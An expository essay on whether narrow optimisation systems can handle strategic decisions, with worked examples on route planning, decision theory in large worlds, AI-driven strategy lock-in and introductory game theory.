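# Can Narrow Optimisation Systems Handle Open-Ended Strategic Decisions?

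## What narrow optimisation is and what makes a decision strategic

A narrow optimisation system is a computer program that searches a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated objective, within one well-defined class of problems. Examples include chess engines, route planners and the software airlines use to assign crews to flights. A strategic decision is a commitment that has long-term effects, is hard to reverse and depends partly on how others respond for its outcome, such as a firm's decision to enter a new market or a government's decision to go to war. Researchers in computer science, management and AI safety disagree about whether narrow systems can make such decisions, or even help much with them.

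Nobody disputes that narrow optimisation systems are good at their own tasks. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and programs that run on an ordinary phone can now beat the strongest human players. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists Go, shogi and protein structure prediction as other tasks at which machines have convincingly outperformed people. But governments do not use chess programs to decide whether to start a war. This may be because war is a larger game and nobody has yet built a large enough program for it, or because the decision requires things that a chess program lacks and more computing power would not supply.

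Allen and McDonald (2026) observe in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI's victories in chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II have not carried over readily to real strategy. They blame this partly on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), which depends on well-structured, repeatable data. That explanation fits a program that reads X-rays better than it fits AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. But AlphaZero also relied on repetition, since it could learn this way only because a computer can play chess millions of times under fixed rules. Breaking an optimisation problem into its parts makes it easier to see what else matters.

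### The parts of an optimisation problem

There are four: a set of options, a model of what each option leads to, an objective that turns each predicted outcome into a score, and a search method. Write $X$ for the set of options, $m(x)$ for the outcome that the model predicts for option $x$, and $f$ for the objective. The system then looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X} f(m(x)),$$

which is the option whose predicted outcome has the lowest score. (If the objective is something to be made large, such as profit, the system looks for the highest.)

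Take a driver who wants to get from A to E on a map with five junctions and seven one-way roads. The road from A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5, C to D takes 8, C to E takes 12 and D to E takes 3. These times are the model. The objective is total minutes, as few as possible. The options are the four routes that lead from A to E:

| Route | Minutes | Number of roads |
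|---|---|---|
| A–B–D–E | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 3 |
| A–C–B–D–E | 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 11 | 4 |
| A–C–D–E | 2 + 8 + 3 = 13 | 3 |
| A–C–E | 2 + 12 = 14 | 2 |

With four routes, a program can add up the time for each and take the smallest total. This soon becomes impractical on larger networks. In a street grid of ten blocks by ten, 184,756 routes lead from one corner to the opposite corner, even for a driver who only heads north or east. Route planners therefore use methods descended from one that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, which never lists the routes. For each junction, the program keeps the shortest time from A found so far. At the start that is 2 minutes for C and 4 for B. C is nearest, so the program follows the roads out of C, which reach B in 3 minutes instead of 4, D in 10 and E in 14. B is now the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with, and the road out of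 B cuts the time to D from 10 minutes to 8. The road out of D then cuts the time to E from 14 minutes to 11. No road takes less than zero minutes, so once a junction is the nearest one left, no detour can shorten the time to it. The minimum time to E is therefore 11 minutes.

The answer depends as much on the other three parts as on the search. Suppose the driver wants the fewest roads instead of the fewest minutes. The best route is then A–C–E, which was the slowest of the four. Or suppose roadworks have stretched the drive from D to E from 3 minutes to 7, but the map is out of date. The search works correctly with the old times, so the program still returns A–C–B–D–E and displays 11 minutes. The drive takes 15, and A–C–E would have taken 14. And if a ferry runs straight from A to E but isn't on the map, no search method will return it.

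*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the same parts to define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, so good results alone don't make it an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. Most neural networks that classify images are narrow systems but not optimisers in this sense, because a training program searched for settings that made few errors, and the finished network generally just applies them.

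Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a reply to that definition, distinguishes two kinds of process that the word "optimiser" can cover. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it, and discard it, using up only computing time. A control process, such as a missile's guidance system, follows a single path through the world, and each step changes which steps are available afterwards. A chess program is both, because it searches over many possible moves before choosing one but can't take back a move it has played. Demski argues that the search in such hybrids can do only as well as its model of the world allows, while what matters is what happens in the real world, as in the small example of the out-of-date map.

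This formal structure also applies beyond roads and board games. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes optimisers whose options are whole configurations of other AI systems, including their prompts, tools and architecture. Its formula also consists of a search space, an evaluation function that returns a single number, and an algorithm. $X$ can be anything, provided that somebody can specify it, predict its results and score them.

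### Narrow, advisory and weak

People arguing about narrow systems tend to mix up three distinctions. A system is narrow or general depending on the range of problems it covers. It advises or acts depending on what happens to its answer. It is weak or strong depending on how good its answer is.

The established terms are confusing. The glossary in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, whereas the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean a computer that really has a mind. Calling narrow AI "weak" is also misleading, because the chess program Stockfish is narrow and no human can beat it.

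*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a cleaner scheme for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades performance against people who have the relevant skill, from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). It treats generality separately, classing Stockfish as superhuman but narrow and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only emerging. ChatGPT's successors are much stronger, but the example still shows that a system can be broad and mediocre. A further scale covers autonomy, from AI as a tool, with a human in full control of the task, to AI as an agent, which runs without supervision. A system's designers and users choose its level of autonomy, and they need not choose the highest level its abilities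 permit.

Whether a system advises or acts often depends on how it is used rather than on the program itself. A chess engine takes in a position and puts out a move. With the same software, a commentator can show that move to an audience, a player in a tournament that allows computer help can consider it and play something else, and an online server can play it without anyone's approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make the same contrast between a financial system that only recommends trades and one that carries out transactions worth millions of dollars by itself.

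Their paper also gives examples of narrow systems that act and general systems that advise, the two combinations people tend to forget. A Waymo self-driving car only drives, but it does so on public roads, among people, and the results can't be undone. ChatGPT-3.5, as a stand-alone chatbot, could translate, write code or discuss a marriage, but it could affect things only through the person who read its reply. On the paper's autonomy scale of 0 to 5, the car scores 4 and the chatbot 2.

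The car scores 2 out of 5 for generality and the chatbot scores 3, so they are closer than their labels would lead a reader to expect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scheme of Morris and colleagues for classifying systems only as "narrow" or "general", because they see generality as a matter of degree. They are probably right, and "narrow" is best read as one end of a range. AlphaGo, the Go program, scores 1, which puts it nearer that end than the car.

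The objection that nobody should ask a chess program about a war could mean several things. It could mean that the program is too weak, which a faster computer could fix. It could mean that the program would act by itself, in which case a human can make the final decision. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed Google Maps as the model for AI of that sort. Or it could mean that the program is too narrow. Neither more computing power nor human control would fix that, because the program has no representation of armies, allies or public opinion to search over.

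### What makes a decision strategic

Management scholars have argued for decades over what strategy is. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that most definitions share the idea that strategy is a purposive process in which decision makers select actions designed to bring about a desired future. This common core is reasonable but too broad, because it also covers a driver who picks the route A–C–B–D–E to reach E in 11 minutes.

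Drawing on earlier literature, Allen and McDonald describe strategic decisions as those that commit resources in ways that shape long-term performance. They list five reasons these decisions are unusually difficult: the decisions are complex, with interdependent parts; the stakes are high; commitments span several periods and are partly irreversible; feedback is late and noisy; and the decisions arise under deep uncertainty, without clear precedents or rules.

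The driver might work for a haulage firm that is considering a large new depot in a region where it has never operated. The depot would need more lorries, more drivers and new customers, none of which makes sense without it. A failure could bankrupt the firm, and much of the money can't be recovered once the depot is built. The firm won't be able to tell from its accounts whether the depot is profitable for three or four years. By then fuel prices and the economy will have changed, so even a good result won't prove that the decision was good. Nobody at the firm has done anything like it before. The firm also uses software to plan thousands of routes a day, and none of those routes presents these difficulties.

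*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) defines strategic decisions by their interdependence with other decisions, rather than by their perceived importance. On this definition, a decision is strategic to the extent that it is interdependent with the organisation's other current decisions, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions at other times. The depot decision meets all three criteria, whereas paying a very large tax bill is important but meets few or none of them.

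Organisations can therefore misjudge which of their decisions are strategic. The *Special Issue Introduction* (2018) by the same three scholars describes a classification by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, which a firm wrongly calls strategic, and "hidden" ones, which are strategic although nobody calls them so. Most hiring is routine, but it can involve hidden decisions, because some appointments are hard to undo, affect what the rest of the organisation can do, and provoke a response from rivals. Daniel Elfenbein and Adina Sterling argue in the same journal issue that these appointments need a different kind of attention from managers. A screening program that handles a thousand ordinary applications well will also process the one that involves a strategic decision, and the input may not show that it is different.

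### What strategy adds to the route planner's problem

Chess has several of the five traits. The pieces depend on one another, a player cannot take a move back, and a mistake on move 12 may not lose the game until move 40. Engines cope with all of this because the rules fix exactly what each move does and because they can play out continuations inside their model as often as time allows. Complexity, irreversibility and delay therefore do not by themselves separate the depot decision from chess. They hurt an optimiser most when it has no reliable model in which to test its moves. The added difficulty of strategic decisions lies in the parts of the problem that the route planner was given ready-made, and it makes them what the economist Herbert Simon called ill-structured problems.

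The most basic added difficulty is that nobody can list all the possibilities. The route planner could work out every route from the roads on its map. The haulage firm can build the depot or not, but it can also rent one, share one with a competitor, buy a local firm, or do something no one has thought of. The outcomes are just as hard to list, since they could depend on a new tunnel, a change in the law on drivers' hours, or a customer going bankrupt. The statistician Leonard Savage used the term "small world" for a decision where the possibilities can be listed, such as choosing a route on the five-junction map.

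Strategic decisions also depend on how other agents respond. One driver's choice of road does not make the journey longer, but software that sends a thousand drivers down the same road at once does, which is a real problem for route planners and a mild version of the strategic one. A rival haulier who hears about the depot may cut prices, open its own depot or offer to merge. The depot's value therefore depends on the rival's response, which in turn depends on what the rival expects the firm to do next. Chess also has an opponent, but the opponent's legal moves are all known and its aim is exactly contrary to the player's. The firm cannot assume that it knows all its rival's options or that their aims are entirely opposed.

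Finally, the goal is unsettled. The driver chose minutes as the objective before the search began, and that choice decided the answer, because A–C–E was the worst route by minutes and the best by number of roads. The owners of the firm want profit, growth, and perhaps family control and no redundancies, but they have never agreed how much of one they would give up for another. Allen and McDonald note that real strategy has no single measure of performance, so managers must weigh outcomes such as profit, revenue and growth against each other. The weights may also change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that some goals change as the environment changes. An owner who sees the plans for the depot may also realise that she would rather sell the firm.

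## Deciding when the possibilities cannot all be listed

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A decision maker starts with a list of states of the world (the ways things could be that she does not control), a list of acts (her options) and a list of consequences (what could happen to her). Each act yields exactly one consequence in each state. Savage set a high standard for the list of states, defining a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in Modica, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, 1991).

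Savage proved that if her preferences among acts are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as though she had given every state $s$ a probability $p(s)$ and every consequence a utility $u$ (a number for how much she values it), and had then picked the act $f$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

This has the same form as the route planner's problem. The acts are the options, the states and their probabilities are part of the model, and expected utility is the objective.

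Suppose the haulage firm wants to enter the new region and can either build a depot or rent one. It lists two states, strong demand (60% likely) and weak demand (40% likely). The table gives the firm's profit in millions of pounds, which can stand in for utility if the firm cares only about expected profit. Renting earns less than building even when demand is weak, because an owner can sell the depot but a tenant has to pay rent until the lease ends.

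| | Strong demand (60%) | Weak demand (40%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | +8 | −3 | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 |
| Rent | +5 | −4 | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 |

The firm builds. Two years later the regional government bans heavy lorries from the area, which nobody at the firm had considered. The building is now almost worthless and the firm loses 20 million. As a tenant it would have lost 4 million, the same as with weak demand. Had the firm listed the ban and given it a probability of 20%, the remaining 80% would have been split into 48% for strong demand and 32% for weak demand. Building would then have been worth 0.48 × 8 − 0.32 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.12 million, and renting 0.48 × 5 − 0.32 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.32 million.

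The firm could not have reached this answer by adjusting its probabilities for strong and weak demand. Building beats renting by 3 million in one state and by 1 million in the other, so it wins whatever the probabilities are. Better market research or a faster computer would not have helped. Bayes' rule, the usual method of learning from evidence, could not have added the ban either, because it only raises or lowers the probabilities of states already on the list, according to how well each one predicted the evidence.

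### Why Savage kept to small worlds

Savage restricted his theory to small worlds and wrote that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to use it elsewhere. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, attributes this restriction to how little Savage's axioms require. A person's choices must be consistent with one another, but her probabilities don't have to be accurate. A gambler who bets consistently at roulette because she feels lucky can satisfy all the axioms.

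On Binmore's reading, a decision-maker needs long preparation to arrive at sensible probabilities before Savage's theory applies. She imagines every possible course of events, asks herself what she would believe after each one, and revises those beliefs until they are consistent. Savage once did this on a small scale in Paris, when he learned that his answers to a puzzle about gambles from the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent and changed them. Once she has finished, nothing can surprise her, and Bayes' rule is only a way to look up conclusions she has already reached. But she can't finish unless she can foresee every course of events. Binmore's example is Isaac Newton, who could not have been expected to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

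Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. "Look before you leap" is good advice in a small world, but in a large one a person has to cross some bridges when she comes to them. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son, quotes Savage as writing that it is beyond our power "to plan a picnic or to play a game of chess" by looking before leaping. Binmore, however, holds that a game is a small world almost by definition, which would make chess a small world.

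Savage and Binmore disagree less than they seem to. The rules of chess determine every legal position, so a player could in principle list every way the game might go, but no one has the time. Savage was thinking of the work of making that list, and Binmore of whether it could be made at all. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) takes the work into account by defining a world as small or big according to its complexity relative to the decision-maker's cognitive ability. By that definition, a faster computer makes chess a smaller world. It helps the haulage firm much less, because the firm has no rules that determine what belongs on its list. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), draws the same contrast in *What’s wrong with game theory*. Most economic situations have no rulebook, so economists have to make up the list of strategies as part of their model, and a different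 list can give a different prediction.

The boundary between small and large worlds is not sharp. Bloch (2007) complains in *Comment on "Making Decisions in Large Worlds" by Ken Binmore* that Savage's distinction is hardly formal or precise, and Savage was not satisfied with it either. Savage thought that, in the extreme case, a person makes a single grand decision about how to live, and a smaller decision is fit for analysis if it reproduces the grand one in miniature. He admitted that nobody could check this without taking the grand decision much too seriously. In the second half of his book, he also tried to develop different methods for large worlds, but Binmore says in *Making decisions in large worlds* that people who know about this attempt usually call it a failure.

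Optimisation can still be useful in a large world. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, compare a manufacturer of soup tins with a manufacturer of aircraft. The first can prove by geometry that no other design uses less tin, while the second cannot foresee all the conditions in which its flight control system will have to work. Passengers still rely on such systems every day. The aircraft manufacturer cannot prove that the best design on its list is the best possible, but it can make up for much of this with test flights. The haulage firm cannot run similar trials because it builds its depot only once.

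### Ambiguity, unknown consequences and missing states

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, identifies three kinds of uncertainty that break Savage's set-up: ambiguity, option uncertainty and state space uncertainty.

Under ambiguity, the decision maker can list the states but can't settle on one probability for each. The usual illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One version holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, even though there may be twice as many black balls as red ones. Binmore notes that this preference nearly disappears in some experiments, apparently because the experimenters gave people less reason to suspect a rigged draw. The haulage firm faces ambiguity if it has no good grounds for putting the chance of strong demand at 60% instead of 30%.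 Economists have many methods for choosing under ambiguity. A common one is to calculate the expected utility of each act under every plausible set of probabilities and choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. But these methods still start from a list of states like Savage's, as *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) points out, so they would not have helped the firm foresee the ban.

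Under option uncertainty, a decision-maker doesn't know what an act will lead to even if she knows the state. With strong demand, the depot might earn 8 million, or it might stand half empty because the firm can't hire enough drivers. Savage raised this objection himself, as *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) records. He proposed splitting the state in two, which here would mean strong demand with enough drivers and strong demand without them. This works whenever the firm can name what the result depends on. Otherwise, the uncertainty remains. Drechsler shows that people who dislike such uncertainty and see none in their present situation will tend to stay as they are.

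State space uncertainty means that the list of states is incomplete, as it was when the firm overlooked the ban. It does the most damage to an optimiser because nothing in the output shows that a state is missing. The program still returns 3.6 million for building and 1.4 million for renting. With ambiguity, by contrast, the program can show that its answer changes with the probabilities, and a firm that worries about drivers can add a column to its table.

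### Can the calculation be repaired?

The simplest repair is to add a state called "something else" and give it a probability such as 10%. The firm then has to enter a profit for each act in that state, but it has nothing to base the figures on. "Something else" could be a lorry ban, which would lose the firm 20 million if it had built, or a new motorway junction next to the depot, which would gain it 30 million. The extra state has no effect on the choice if the firm enters the same figure for building and renting, but if the figures differ, the firm's guess may determine the choice.

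Modica works out how somebody would choose if she merely suspected that her list of possible states was incomplete. She would prefer 5 million for certain to an act that yields 5 million in every state on her list, because something she hasn't listed could intervene. The more she distrusted her model, the larger the gap between the two would be. But her suspicion would not change how she ranked uncertain acts against each other. The firm could therefore have a reason to sell its plans to a competitor for cash, but suspicion alone would not give it a reason to rent instead of build.

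The firm can also add to the list over time. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) argues that further thought often changes the choice and that people should enlarge their models as they go. In Savage's ideal, by contrast, everything relevant is already implicit in the decision maker's model, so spelling out more of it can never change her choice.

Binmore has proposed a way to calculate once this has happened. Suppose that the firm hears of a possible ban before it has signed anything. The new event's lower probability is that of the largest event on the old list wholly inside it, and its upper probability is that of the smallest event on the old list containing it. In Ellsberg's urn, where only the share of red balls is known, drawing a white ball has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. If a ban would have shown up in the firm's old categories as weak demand, its lower probability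 is 0 and its upper probability is 0.4. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Binmore argues for giving the two equal weight, which gives 0.2 for the ban. Weak demand without a ban also gets 0.2. If the firm treats these numbers as ordinary probabilities (a simplification of Binmore's rule), building is now worth 0.2 million and renting 1.4 million, so it rents.

That is the right answer, but it depends heavily on the type of average used. In his 2017 paper, Binmore finds the geometric mean more attractive than the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean of 0 and 0.4 is 0, so the ban would again have no effect on the calculation. If a ban could come at any level of demand, its probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the midpoint of one half would reflect only the firm's ignorance. Binmore describes the proposal as the beginnings of a theory. More fundamentally,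 the firm can use it only after somebody has thought of the ban.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask instead when an incomplete list does no harm. They compare the choice of someone who considers only part of the world with the choice she would make if she were aware of everything. The two choices agree if a pair of conditions holds. One is that the matters she considers are statistically independent of those she doesn't. The other concerns her utility. If $u_r$ is the utility from the matters she considers and $u_u$ the utility from the rest, her total utility must have the form

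$$u = u_r + u_u + k\,u_r u_u,$$

where $k$ is a constant for which $1 + k u_r$ and $1 + k u_u$ are always positive. When $k$ is zero, the two utilities simply add up, and the unlisted matters raise or lower the value of all her listed options equally. When $k$ is not zero, they can widen or narrow the gaps between the options but never reverse their order.

A rise in the firm's office insurance would satisfy these conditions because it costs the same whether the firm builds or rents, but the lorry ban would not, because it would cost the firm 16 million more if it builds than if it rents. The result also helps to explain why route planners can use such simple models. A road map leaves out nearly everything, but very few of the omissions affect which road is faster. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and strategic decisions are especially unlikely to meet them, because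 so many outside events change what each option is worth. A firm also can't check whether its decision meets them, since half of the comparison consists of things it hasn't thought of. Grant and Quiggin suggest that the firm can infer from past surprises that its list is probably incomplete, and add rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, turns this kind of caution into a procedure. Analysts simulate each option in many scenarios, often thousands, without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is. They look for the conditions in which an option fails badly, then revise it or replace it with one that does acceptably well in most scenarios. They often measure failure by regret, the difference between what an option earns in a scenario and what the best option would have earned. In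 the firm's case, the regret from renting is 3 million if demand is strong and 1 million if it is weak, while the regret from building is 16 million if the ban comes. The worst regret is much smaller for renting, so a cautious firm rents, without needing to estimate the probability of a ban.

The method therefore handles ambiguity well, but it still needs the ban to be among the scenarios, because without it the analysis shows no regret from building. A computer can partly make up for this by varying the assumptions far more widely than a planning committee would, which turns up combinations no one had considered. Options that are easy to reverse, like a short lease, also help because they tend to hold up against events nobody simulated.

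### When firms hand strategy to AI

All these repairs concern a single decision. A firm that makes many decisions can learn from the results, but Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, argue that this learning can stop before it has corrected everything the firm's first model got wrong. Their results are theorems about a hypothetical industry in which every firm leaves the choice of strategy to its own AI system, since they know of no firm that does this from start to finish.

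Each system in the model has an awareness frame, which consists of a catalogue of business models, a catalogue of outcomes that the system can record, and a forecasting model that connects them. The catalogues are finite but can hold trillions of entries or more, including combinations that no firm has ever used. A retailer's system whose catalogue includes cheap shops and high-quality shops might propose a shop that offers good quality at a low price, which could be new to the whole industry. But if the system records quality as a single scale, it can't propose a shop for customers who mean something different by quality until someone adds that distinction.

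Each period, the system updates its forecasts with the latest results and estimates the discounted profit from each business model over a fixed number of periods ahead. The firm then adopts the model with the highest estimate. The system receives results only for business models that the firm has adopted.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that the industry eventually comes very close to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each firm's system then chooses the best option according to its own forecasts, and its forecasts of what the firm goes on to experience are almost exactly right. But its forecasts for options the firm never adopts can be badly wrong. Unlike in an ordinary equilibrium, a firm might therefore gain a great deal by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, but have no evidence that it would.

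The proof depends on two assumptions that favour the AI. The true account of how the firm's choices lead to results must be among the system's candidate theories, and the probabilities that govern the market must never change. As results come in, theories that predict them badly lose weight, so the forecasts approach the truth. But if two theories agree about the option in use and disagree about another, results from the option in use change both theories' weights equally, and no number of those results can show which theory is correct.

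Their main example has two firms, each with a system that chooses between low, medium and high output. At the start, each system forecasts profits of 837 for low output, 778 for medium and 534 for high, so both choose low. With so little on the market, the price is high, and each firm earns 1,013, apart from random noise. A firm that switched to medium output while its rival stayed at low would earn 1,125. Neither tries it, because its forecast for medium output is still 778. Customers keep paying the price a cartel would charge, although the firms never made an agreement and neither threatens to punish the other.

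Such an industry can look lively from the outside. One business model in the catalogue might be to research and launch new products, and a firm that had settled on it permanently would still release something new every year.

### Why the search stops

A single firm with two options illustrates the effect of the planning horizon. The firm's old business earns 10 million a year. Its system estimates that a new business has a 25% chance of earning 13 million a year and a 75% chance of earning 4 million, and a one-year trial would show which profit it earns. The trial year has an expected profit of 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 4 = 6.25 million. The firm would then keep the better business, so each later year has an expected profit of 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 10 = 10.75 million.

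| Years the system looks ahead | Keep the old business | Try the new business for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 6.25 + 2 × 10.75 = 27.75 |
| 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 6.25 + 9 × 10.75 = 103 |

The trial costs 3.75 million in its first year and brings in an average of 0.75 million extra in each later year, so it needs more than five later years to recover its cost. A system that looks three years ahead counts only two of them and keeps the old business. A year later, it has learned nothing about the new business and its three-year period has moved forward by a year, so it again compares 30 million for keeping the old business with 27.75 million for running the trial. The firm will never run the trial, even if the new business would earn 13 million, and the old business will keep earning exactly what the system forecasts.

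A longer horizon solves the problem here but not in general. Suppose the system looks ahead without limit but counts each year's profit as worth 10% less than the previous year's. An endless income of 1 million a year, starting next year, is then worth 9 million today. If the system gives the new business a 10% chance of success, the trial costs 5.1 million and the later gains are worth only 2.7 million, so the firm still doesn't run the trial. In Neshenko and Ryall's example, the two producers also stay at low output however far ahead their systems look. A short horizon makes lock-in more likely, but pessimism about an untried option can cause it on its own.

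A well-known remedy among programmers is to make the system try a random option now and then. Many learning programs do this, but Neshenko and Ryall's systems don't. Random trials cost a website little when it is choosing between two headlines. But a firm can't open depots or merge with competitors at random to see what happens, because each attempt could cost it millions and it can't undo them.

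### Adding an option from outside

In the model, a manager can break the lock-in by adding a business model that the catalogue lacks. The system extends its forecasts to cover the addition and starts learning again, and the industry eventually settles into another self-confirming equilibrium, which could be better or worse for the firm. When an outcome occurs that the system has no category for, it adds the category without a manager's help. It would add the lorry ban to its list only once the ban was in force.

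Managers may decide to leave the system alone. Looking for a new business model costs money and may turn up nothing, and adopting one can unsettle a profitable market. For a new business model that would cut the firm's costs, Neshenko and Ryall find that the search is worthwhile only if

$$\eta\,\delta^{d}\,(2\omega-1)\,\frac{s}{1-\delta} \;>\; K+\varphi+\eta\,(1-\delta^{d})\,V.$$

The left side is the expected gain, which depends on the chance $\eta$ that the search succeeds, the yearly saving $s$, the discount factor $\delta$, the number of years $d$ that the market takes to settle again, and the chance $\omega$ that it returns to its comfortable pattern rather than fierce competition. The right side is the expected cost, where $K$ is the price of the search, $\varphi$ is the expected loss from retaliation and disruption, and $V$ is the value of carrying on as before.

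Suppose that the search has an even chance of success and would save 2 million a year, with $\delta = 0.9$, $d = 2$, $\omega = 0.8$, and $K$ and $\varphi$ at 1 million each. The gain is 4.86 million. The manager should search if carrying on as before is worth 20 million, because the cost is then 3.9 million, but not if it is worth 100 million, because the cost rises to 11.5 million. Her reasons for looking beyond the system are therefore weaker the more profitable it has made the firm. If she thinks a return to the comfortable pattern is no more likely than fierce competition, searching is never worthwhile.

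The exact threshold is not very reliable. The formula assumes that the firm earns nothing while the market settles, which overstates the cost of a successful search. It also assumes that a collapse into fierce competition would cost the firm no more than the saving, although Neshenko and Ryall describe profits in that case as close to zero. These simplifications bias the threshold in opposite directions, and the general point about comfortable firms holds despite both.

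### Who notices what is missing

Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can sense when their frame is incomplete and look for what is missing, and that current types of AI system cannot. They report that colleagues object almost reflexively to the idea that people have anything to add, and they leave open how long their assumption will hold. Much of their evidence about AI dates from 2017 to 2024, including a 2023 study in which AI systems did much worse than people on abstract puzzles. Models have improved too much since then for this evidence to show what 2026 systems cannot do.

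As the two acknowledge in a note, the result about renewal needs only the weaker assumption that the manager knows of some options the system doesn't. But then the new option need not come from a person. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) describes a program that builds small-world models and has a second layer that searches for better ones. It gives conditions under which the successive models converge on the probabilities of the larger world. The designer still has to define the space of models that the second layer searches, so the program can consider more possibilities but is still limited. A general-purpose language model could also suggest business models that the firm's catalogue lacks, although language models tend to favour exploiting the existing business.

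People are not reliable at this either. Neshenko and Ryall cite a 2002 study of "capability traps" by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, in which managers who learned only from the results of their own choices invested too little in improving their firm's processes. A board that plans three years ahead and has never tried the new business would turn it down for the same reason as the program in the example.

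AI might make organisations settle faster, and Neshenko and Ryall stress that settling can happen quickly. However, their theorem guarantees only that organisations settle eventually, with no limit on how long they take. A system that sets prices every hour gets thousands of results a year. One that decides where to build depots may wait years for a single useful result. By the time its forecasts are accurate, the market will probably have changed, and the theorem assumes that it does not. Lock-in of this kind is therefore a more immediate risk for pricing than for choosing depot sites.

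They recommend that managers in firms that do use such systems regularly review the frame, and they list persistent forecast errors among the signs that it needs changing. The lorry ban would cause forecast errors as soon as it came, but in the case of the untried business there would be none to see, because every forecast the firm can check is correct. To catch the second kind of problem, managers would have to review the frame on a fixed schedule, even in years when the system has made no mistakes.

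## Deciding when the outcome depends on other agents

Suppose the haulage firm has managed to list every possibility, including the lorry ban. It still can't simply put a probability on a rival haulier's plans, as it does with weak demand, because those plans depend on what the rival expects the firm to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, calls each party an agent or player and the situation a game. Optimisation works very well in some games and badly in others, and the difference has surprisingly little to do with how complex the game is.

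### Two payoff tables

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each put down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. Ann wins a pound from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a pound from Ann if they don't. The first number in each cell is Ann's gain and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Ann: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

If Ann always shows heads, Ben will notice and win every round. But if she tosses her coin and shows whichever side comes up, nothing Ben does can hurt her. When he shows heads with probability $q$, her average gain per round is

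$$\tfrac12\,[q-(1-q)] + \tfrac12\,[(1-q)-q] = 0,$$

whatever $q$ is. She doesn't need to predict Ben, or even to know whether he is any good at the game. Ben can protect himself in the same way. When both toss their coins they are in equilibrium, which means that neither could gain by switching strategy alone.

Now suppose the firm and a haulier from a neighbouring region could both save money by exchanging trailers at a shared site. A city lies between them, and each has to lease a yard north or south of it before learning which side the other has chosen. They save 4 million pounds each if they pick the same side and nothing if they don't.

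| | Other haulier: north | Other haulier: south |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: north | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Firm: south | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

This game has two obvious equilibria, both north and both south. (There is also a third, in which both companies toss a coin and save 2 million each on average.) Leasing in the north is the firm's best choice if the other company goes north, but saves nothing if it goes south. The most the firm can guarantee itself is an average saving of 2 million, by tossing a coin, which is half of what it would save if both companies chose the same side. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the calculation is already complete. The firm needs to know something about the other company, such as whether it already owns land to the south, and might find out with a phone call.

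In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that Ann's comfortable position is not peculiar to pennies. His minimax theorem covers every game with two players, a finite number of options for each, and payoffs that always sum to zero, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $A$ be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose their rows and columns. Then

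$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; v.$$

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee herself on average, even if her opponent knows her probabilities and replies as well as he can. The right side is the lowest average he can hold her to, even if she knows his probabilities. Both sides equal $v$, the value of the game, which is 0 in matching pennies. An option can be a complete plan for a long game, covering what to do after any sequence of moves and with any hand of cards, so the theorem also applies to two-player poker. Once somebody has written out the table, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can efficiently find a strategy that guarantees the row player an average of at least $v$.

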